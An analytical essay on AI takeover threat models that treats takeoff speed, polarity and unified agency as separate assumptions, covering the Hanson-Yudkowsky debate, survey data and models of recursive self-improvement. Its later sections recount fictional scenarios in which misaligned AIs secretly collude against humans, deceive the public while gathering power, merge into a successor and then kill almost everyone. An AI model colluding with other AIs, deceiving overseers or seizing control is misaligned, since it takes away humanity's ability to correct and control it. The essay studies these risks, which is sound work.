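# Takeoff speed, polarity and unified agency as separate assumptions in AI threat models

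## The classic AI takeover scenario and the three assumptions inside it

In AI risk research, a threat model describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which systems would be involved, what abilities and aims they would have, and how the catastrophe would unfold step by step. Researchers have proposed many threat models, but one is so much better known than the others that people outside the field often assume it is the only one.

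In rough outline, the classic scenario starts when a laboratory builds an AI system that can do AI research about as well as the human staff. The system improves its own design, the improved version does the same work better, and within days or months it has surpassed every person, company and government. Training has also given it a goal that nobody chose, different from the one the laboratory was aiming for. By the time anyone finds this out, nobody can overrule the system, and what happens to the world depends on that goal.

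Anyone who tells this story assumes three things. The first, about takeoff speed, is that the AI's rise takes days or months rather than decades. The second, about polarity (the number of actors that no other actor can overrule), is that there is only one such actor. The third, unified agency, is that whatever ends up on top is a single agent with one stable set of goals. This last assumption is easy to miss because the story is about an "it" from the first line. But a company running ten thousand AI programs, each doing its own task on request, could also end up on top, and it would be odd to describe those programs as sharing one set of goals.

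(That the goal is a bad one is a further assumption again. It can fail while the other three hold, since a single dominant AI might have goals that people are happy with.)

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI. It is only one possible cause of a fast takeoff, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* mentions another possibility, in which $10,000 of computing power might buy an AI with an IQ of 100 and $50,000 might buy one with an IQ of 500. Someone could then cause a fast takeoff just by spending more money, without any system improving itself. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world, whether or not the holder does so. The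 holder could be an AI or a government with obedient AI tools.

### Where the story came from

The oldest part of the scenario is self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

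Good was hopeful about all this. His opening sentence reads, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." His argument covers less than the classic story does. It gives a reason to expect acceleration but no timescale, and it leaves open whether one machine gets far ahead of the rest of the world or the machines of fifty laboratories improve together.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued at length about both speed and dominance through late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

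Yudkowsky started from the difference between an optimizer and the things it produces. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not redesign natural selection. Human brains produced science, but scientists still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In both cases the products improved while the process that made them stayed much the same, apart from rare exceptions such as sex and writing. An AI that could rewrite itself down to the machine code would break this pattern because it would be improving the optimizer itself.

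He illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the barrow's position *x* follows *dx/dt = c* and its graph is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance the barrow has already gone, *dx/dt = kx*, the graph is an exponential. For AI he expected a threshold. Below it, the system is too weak to make useful changes to itself and the curve stays flat, as it would for a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Above it, the system's self-improvement accelerates rapidly, or "fooms". In what he admitted was a naive version of the timing argument, he guessed that an AI which fooms at all would take less than a week or more than a century, because the range in between is a fairly narrow target.

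None of this yet implies that one project wins. Hanson's paraphrase of the case adds the missing step, which is that a system with a faster growth rate eventually overtakes the others, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer could then go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky replied with his own version, the one about curves. Hanson's step works only if the fast growth stays inside the one system, because rivals that can copy the improvements get the faster rate too.

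Hanson questioned this by asking readers whether anyone would invest in an imaginary firm called UberTool, which keeps its best inventions to itself, uses each tool to build the next, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying something like it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computer tools to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough, Engelbart's group should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

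Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. The pioneers of farming and industry won by a much smaller margin, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

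Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. He seems to have the stronger argument about Engelbart, because people did all of the inventing in that laboratory, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that does the inventing itself. Hanson's point about leaks still holds, though, because it doesn't depend on who or what makes the discoveries.

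Hanson expected rapid economic growth but doubted that a single team would outgrow everyone else during it. When Yudkowsky credited him with predicting an economy that doubles every six months, Hanson corrected him and said his guess was a week to a month. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Readers have nonetheless tended to remember the debate as slow against fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces Hanson as someone who expected gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That description fits his view of how innovations accumulate, but not his estimate of how fast the economy would grow.

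Yudkowsky did not think that safety depended on the answer. He also feared "nonlocal" fooms, in which many AIs rise together, because he thought such AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of the legal system. He expected AIs to escape many of the problems that make human conspiracies hard to hold together, since an AI can inspect the source code of its advisers and watch all its investments at once. He also objected when Hanson used "unfriendly" for any competitor that dominates the others, because a mind more powerful than all the rest might still leave people alone. In a 2013 technical report, he gave local and distributed intelligence explosions a section of their own. Yudkowsky and Hanson were thus already treating speed, dominance and goals as different questions, even if the version of the debate that spread afterwards treated them as one.

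Readers similarly simplified Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that introduced most people to the scenario. The combination of three assumptions is partly Bostrom's own. Then a philosopher at Oxford, he named the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and argued that a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. But he also discussed takeoffs that last decades or longer, and he spent a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which several powers remain.

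### What researchers believed in 2020

By then, the people working on these risks were far from agreed on the classic story. In August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a set of threat models to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, some independent and others at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held, and to estimate how likely it was that each scenario was the one that happened.

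The wording of one option, labelled "Superintelligence", contains all three assumptions. In it, a "single AI system" with goals hostile to humanity "quickly" becomes capable enough for "complete world domination". Two others, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, involve many AI systems that gain the influence people used to have. The remaining options were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse of AI, and "other scenarios".

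| Scenario, given an AI catastrophe | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 15–18% | 10–12.5% |
| Other scenarios | 25% | 20% |

The best-known scenario got about a sixth of the probability, no more than its rivals, and "other" got more than any of them. People sometimes quote a finer breakdown that gives 16 percent to the superintelligence scenario, 16 and 18 percent to Christiano's two, and 26 percent to war and misuse together. The first three figures fit the published range, but the 26 percent does not, because war and misuse each had a mean of at least 15 percent and so must total at least 30.

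Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70 percent or more, while the middle half of the answers on the superintelligence scenario ran from 5 to 20 percent. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke later warned a reader against using the numbers to calculate research priorities, partly because the scenarios overlap.

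Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the survey's respondents had already made careers of worrying about AI, and that they leaned slightly towards the dangers closest to their own work, with policy people more concerned about war and misuse. The survey therefore doesn't show what AI researchers in general thought. It also dates from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so it isn't a reliable guide to opinion today. But the respondents were the right people to ask whether the field's own specialists took the bundle for granted at the time, and most of them did not.

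Clarke and colleagues later wrote that naming the scenario after Bostrom's book was probably a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and theirs is just the one they think most people remember.

### What a refutation refutes

In the same survey, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that respondents' views of fast takeoff may not have changed, and that they may simply have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first. A single probability for a scenario that combines fast takeoff, one winner and one agent can fall because of doubts about any of these assumptions, or for an unrelated reason. It is worth considering the assumptions separately because the combined probability can't distinguish between these explanations.

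Arguments against the classic story have the same problem. Refuting one of its assumptions is enough to refute the story, but people who have done that often talk as if they had dealt with the danger. If Hanson is right about leaks, no single project will get far ahead of the rest of the world. The economy might still double every month, and the AIs doing most of the work might still act together against the people they work for. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AIs to respect the existing legal system because their own protections would depend on it. But that is a separate argument about coordination, and the point about leaks doesn't support it.

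A slow takeoff is not necessarily safe either. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) compares the conventional "decisive" hypothesis, an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI-induced disruptions gradually weaken economic and political structures until they cross a critical threshold. The likelihood of the accumulative hypothesis is open to dispute, but evidence that AI improves gradually does not rule it out.

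People can make the same mistake with the third assumption, unified agency. A convincing case that AI products are bounded tools with no goals of their own would be a good argument against it, but a government with a large enough lead in such tools would still hold a decisive strategic advantage.

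## Takeoff speed: what is supposed to be fast

People who argue about whether takeoff will be fast are often measuring different things. Some look at how long AI takes to move from one level of ability to another, some at how quickly the world economy grows, and some at whether progress departs from its earlier trend. The same forecast can count as fast on one measure and slow on another. A few definitions also depend on how many projects are in the lead, which is a question about polarity.

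### Calendar time, world output and past trends

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long a system takes to go from roughly human intelligence to vastly more intelligence than all of humanity combined. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists his three ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. These ranges seem to leave out takeoffs that last weeks. By these standards, a classic AI takeover that took six months would be a moderate takeoff, even though it would seem fast to almost anyone living through it.

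It is hard to say when to start timing a takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that collects rival definitions, describes an objection from the researcher Tobias Baumann. He expects AI to overtake people in some fields and not in others, so there may be no moment when it reaches "human level". He would instead measure how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises. He would also allow for "political time", which adjusts calendar time for how fast society is changing.

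Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. The world economy now grows at roughly 3 percent a year and needs more than twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth at about six times the present rate, followed by faster growth. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one, and a worse version of human-level AI would already be worth a great deal. A third possibility is that output never doubles within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff".

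But output can lag far behind ability. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore separates "capabilities takeoff speed" (how quickly AI improves) from "impact takeoff speed" (how quickly its effect on the world grows). A laboratory might have a system that outperforms every living scientist while economic growth is still ordinary, because factories, hospitals and regulators need time to make use of it. If the system took over before they had done so, there would be no unusual growth for Christiano's test to measure.

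The remaining definition calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows the trend extrapolated from past progress. Katja Grace, who has studied sudden jumps in technology, measures the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. If a metric has risen by ten points a year and one invention adds a hundred points overnight, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Which past to extrapolate from is open to argument, since a forecast based on the eighteenth century would have got the nineteenth badly wrong.

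A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where height changes continuously but the slopes are very steep. The blog post discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That takeoff is gradual and continuous, and moderate on Bostrom's scale. People had been calling this kind of scenario a slow takeoff, a name Davidson thinks is wrong.

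A discontinuity can also happen without a fast takeoff. Suppose somebody finishes the first working simulation of a human brain. A simulation that is 99 percent complete presumably has far less than 99 percent of the abilities, so the last step would be a large jump. But if the finished simulation ran a thousand times slower than a person and better hardware took thirty years to arrive, the jump would come at the start of a slow takeoff.

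### Definitions that also count the projects

In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, a "hard" takeoff meant that a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. This definition assumes a unipolar outcome as well as speed. If "soft" then means "not hard", as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* suggests, a takeoff in which fifty laboratories all go from human level to superintelligence in the same week counts as soft, even though most people will expect a soft takeoff to leave them time to react.

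Some alternatives have the same fault. The researcher Kaj Sotala has used "individual" and "collective" takeoff, which are at least clearly about numbers. But a reader replying to the post took individual takeoff to mean that "a coherent, agentic system" is improving. On that reading, "individual" means both that there is one leader and that the leader is a single agent, and it doesn't describe speed at all.

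*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, does better by treating four questions separately. It interprets the views of the best-known participants in the debate as follows.

| | Intelligence explosion? | Jump above trend without self-improvement? | Economic growth afterwards | Many comparably powerful systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
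| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| A sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

Hanson's row is the most useful here because he expects very fast growth without an explosion or a jump. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about the explosion but expects it to produce many powerful systems.

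### How AI research could speed itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines able to design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easier ones first, so later improvements take more work. AI progress accelerates only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

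A simple model describes the returns to software research with one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Efficiency has doubled when the software gets the same results from half the computing power. The model can be applied to a hypothetical case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

1. To double the software once, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
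2. To double it again, the total has to grow by the same factor from its new, larger size. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the first.
3. The software is now twice as good, so the same chips do twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is exactly 1, the growing difficulty and the growing ability cancel out, and the doublings come at a steady pace. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 3 months, ten doublings (which make the software about a thousand times as good) take 19 months instead of the 30 they would take at a steady pace. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

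The figure of 1.2 is an estimate from Davidson and Houlden (2025), who gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They built on Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Putting both ends of the range into the formula shows that it is wider than it looks.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 3 months |
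|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | under 8 months |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same estimate, along with others, and concludes that the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. (The research organisation also describes explosions that depend on better or more plentiful chips.)

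Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, so 2.5-fold is a crude stand-in for growth in research effort. Estimates of efficiency gains in the largest models run from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. These figures put *r* between 1 and 2.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises a similar concern about estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which fall on both sides of 1 and depend on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs.

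A value of *r* below 1 wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slow, though. Forethought distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, from the progress that follows. Suppose automating the research cuts the software's first doubling to one month and *r* is 0.8. Progress slows from then on, but the software still gets a thousand times better in about two years.

### What the formula leaves out

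The curve leaves out delays such as training time. Forethought estimates that software might improve by about twelve orders of magnitude, or forty doublings, before it reaches physical limits. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, the fortieth would take one day, but training a new leading model currently takes about three months. Laboratories can adjust a finished model faster than that, and AI might help shorten training, but the far end of the curve is still not a literal forecast.

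The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the simple model assumes that thinking alone drives progress. If experiments matter too, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need, the model overstates the case for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments.

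How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, thinking is a good substitute for computing power, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. The other model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, and in it more thinking achieves little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

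One reply is that the stock of chips needn't stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop to the technological one, in which AI raises output and the extra output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors made growth explosive within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as tasks were automated fast enough. This is a decent reply to the claim that an explosion is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that takeoff could not happen in weeks, because loops that pass through the wider economy take longer.

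In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement past a critical point would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". Luuk argues that intelligence helps in choosing what to test but doesn't make the test shorter. In his simulation, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took a hundred. The simulation assumes that tests have a fixed length, so the result illustrates his argument more than it supports it. Luuk also accepts that trial and error can go much faster in purely digital work, which includes a good deal of AI research. His objection therefore applies more to an AI that has to invent new physical technology than to one that is rewriting software.

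The formula also has no term for who does the research. The total could come from one secret project or from fifty laboratories that publish everything. If the fifty worked separately and learned nothing from one another, each would have its own total and starting point, but with the same *r*, their doubling times would shorten at the same rate. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that even in an intelligence explosion, progress could accelerate uniformly, so that no project gets a chance to pull ahead. A high *r* is therefore evidence for acceleration, but it is not by itself evidence that a single project will win.

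The formula doesn't assume unified agency either. Research input is an amount of work, and the calculation is the same whether one AI with its own plan did that work or ten thousand programs each tested one idea on request and then stopped. The formula requires only that the results feed into the next generation of software.

### Measurements in 2026

The most familiar measure of recent progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks.

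This is very fast, but it doesn't show that AI is causing the speed. Growing budgets and staffs could produce a steady doubling without any feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. The strength of the feedback loop therefore needs to be measured separately from the speed of progress.

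In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. They calculated that each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself with no growth in staff or computing power. Their rough estimate of the actual gain, based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, is about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. On these numbers, better models do speed up AI research, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and think the gain per point has been rising.

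If the loop did cross the threshold, it might not stay there. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and the acceleration would stop until AI learned to improve the other one too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". AI might also get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most of the work in the economy. A takeoff could then be fast inside the laboratories and hard to detect outside them. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors reviewed these and other reasons why an acceleration might not last. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

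Tadepalli's paper, from late October 2026, gives a more even forecast. He objects to models that treat research as one quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore replaces *r* with two numbers. The first is for efficiency, the amount of research a given stock of chips can do on tasks that AI already handles. The second is for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and it measures how quickly AI progress lifts the limit set by tasks that still need people. Both numbers have to be above 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people still hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

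Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 percent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew each input at random from its uncertainty distribution, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases. This is compatible with the result from Cunningham and colleagues, because they estimated how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli asked whether it would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued. His model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments prevents the explosion, so giving weight to the experiments objection would bring the chance below 49 percent.

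Most of the uncertainty that Tadepalli could trace to a single input came from the rate at which AI software gets more efficient. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The laboratories could narrow the range by publishing how much computing power they have used to train their models since 2024, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

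## Polarity: how many powers dominate, and how to count them

An intelligence explosion could end with one actor in charge of the world or with several. Judging which is more likely requires deciding what counts as one actor. For example, three American companies with equally good models might count as three actors, or as one if the President can order them to merge.

A pole is an actor that no other actor can overrule. To overrule an actor is to stop it or make it change course against its will, by force if necessary. An actor that another could overrule is not a pole, even if none ever does. A world with one pole is unipolar, and a world with several is multipolar. The actor can be a state, a company, an AI system or a coalition, but a coalition counts only if its members can't back out when it suits them. If every possible alliance counted, there would be hardly any poles, because all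 the other countries acting together could overrule almost any country.

### One highest level of decision

A unipolar world is a "singleton" if its one pole is actually in charge. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

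His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. He also allowed for singletons that nobody runs. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people had adopted it and could catch cheats, the holdouts would do better by joining, and the code would spread to everyone. If it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour towards some goal, it would count as a singleton. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

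A singleton doesn't have to be a single mind. Bostrom wrote that it "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life if it enforced only a few background rules and left everything else alone.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AIs instead, calling an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. A world government that ran fifty superintelligences and could switch off any of them would be unipolar by Bostrom's test, but it looks multipolar by theirs if the fifty have any real influence. Their definition suits their purpose because they are writing about autonomous AIs that seek power, and they expect such AIs to push everybody else aside. It works less well for separating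 the assumptions in a threat model, because it requires every pole to be an AI agent.

Whether a power counts as a singleton also depends on the size of the domain. Bostrom would not call a government of the whole Earth a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, and he thought many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

### Governments, treaties and companies

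Two fictional scenarios are useful for testing the definition because they give dates and describe who controls what. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows an American company, OpenBrain, whose main rival is a Chinese company, DeepCent. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) starts instead with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. A definition that doesn't work for these scenarios probably won't work for a real takeoff, though neither scenario is evidence that its events will happen.

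A world government that runs many AI systems is one pole if it can overrule each of them. This depends more on its actual control than on its legal authority. If the police, the power grid and the data centres all run on AI systems that could refuse orders together, the government has only legal authority. The group of AIs is then the pole, or there are several poles if the AIs would fight among themselves.

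A treaty that binds every AI power is a singleton only if no signatory can break it and get away with it. In the AI Futures Project story, the United States, China and a few other countries agree to pause AI development. In the first months, the arrangement is multipolar because the signatories could still walk out. It depends on shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips, and it could collapse at any time. By the end of the year, a new AI called Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips, is enforcing the same treaty. The arrangement is now unipolar, even though no country has conquered another.

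A company with two rival models is at most one pole, provided its managers can switch off either model, and it may not be a pole at all if the state can overrule it. In the same story, the President uses the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives the government powers over private industry, to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor. OpenBrain had been ahead of its American rivals all year, but its lead didn't protect it because the state had power over all of them.

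### When two AIs merge

The hardest case is when two powers bargain to become one, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. By 2028 OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, has nearly complete control of the company's computing power and advises most of the American government. DeepCent-2 has similar influence in China. Both AIs are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their developers intended, and from each other's. They secretly agree to support one another against the humans while both countries amass new weapons.

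In 2029 the AIs propose ending the arms race by having both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. In fact, it inherits the misaligned goals of both its predecessors. After the replacement it has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everybody with biological weapons.

There are two poles in 2028, and they merge into one by the end of 2029 without either defeating the other. The takeoff is over well before the merger, since AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. The world is therefore multipolar during the takeoff and unipolar two years later, so a claim about polarity needs to specify a date.

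It isn't clear exactly when the two powers become one. In *AI 2027*, a side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as everything its adversary had. Each side's ability to act alone shrinks as the replacement continues, and becomes too small to matter at some point before the replacement is complete.

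The deal also depends on technology that doesn't exist. Each AI must be able to build a successor that reliably keeps its share of the bargain, which the scenario describes as impossible today, and to check that the other side is really replacing its machines. If either condition failed, the two poles would have only an ordinary alliance, which either could abandon.

In the AI Futures Project version, three AIs agree to divide up the universe beyond Earth. A Chinese AI gets 50 percent, a stateless AI gets 25 percent, and an American AI looks after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 enforces the split, but the three AIs keep their own goals. Both stories therefore end with a single highest authority, but the AIs' aims merge in only one of them. The second story's author said that he had tried other endings and run into problems with them, and that he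 didn't know whether this reflected reality or his own lack of imagination. Two related stories are not enough to conclude that rival AIs tend to merge.

### Having an advantage, using it and keeping it

Consensus-1 has a decisive strategic advantage for months before it attacks. It waits because it wants to succeed reliably and can improve its chances by gathering more power. The world is already unipolar during those months, though very few people would say so. Leaders remain in their roles, and the public grows more trusting every week.

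In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down. It therefore has a good chance of taking control but does not yet have a decisive advantage.

Getting such an advantage, using it and setting up an order that lasts are separate steps, and Bostrom claimed only that each makes the next possible. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. The resulting singleton might be permanent if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. But a government might get the lead and decline to use it, out of respect for the law or fear of what its rivals would do in their last weeks of independence. If those rivals then caught up, the world would go back to having several poles. A government that did take control might lose it to a coup.

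A lasting order can also arise without anyone first gaining an advantage. Bostrom suggested that support for a singleton might grow gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe that showed the cost of failing to coordinate, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions. This evidence seems fairly weak, because the trend hasn't yet included the step he predicted, from many sovereign states to one authority. His prediction also has no bearing on takeoff, since a world could have five poles throughout the 2030s and a singleton in 2300.

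### Who is in the lead now

The easiest thing to measure is which AI model is best. Single benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These figures date from around the start of July 2026.

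The median model stays at the top for seven weeks, and its stay ends even if the model that replaces it comes from the same company. How contested the lead appears therefore depends heavily on whether we count models or companies.

| Unit counted | Changes of lead on Epoch's index | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | February 2024 to about July 2026 |
| Companies | 12 | March 2023 to an unspecified later date |
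| Countries | 0 | 2023 to at least December 2025 |

The figure for companies comes from Globaia, an undated dashboard built on Epoch's data, so it deserves less weight than the others. Its top score is 174, compared with 161 in June 2026, which suggests that the dashboard covers a longer period than the count of models does. For countries, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. On the same index, therefore, the lead has changed every few weeks or not at all since 2023, depending on what is counted.

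Another common indicator is the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A short gap would make it hard for any developer to keep an ability to itself. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months, or 8 index points, for January to May 2026, after estimating about three months in October 2025. For particular skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent gaps of about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the overall gap has widened. But cyber capabilities matter much more than furniture assembly to who could overrule whom, and there the open models trail by more than the four-month average.

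Gaps measured this way give the time since the leaders were where the follower is now. A clock-time lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current position, which could be longer or shorter. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) makes a similar point using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different combined measure. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a proprietary model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best proprietary model had already reached 60.

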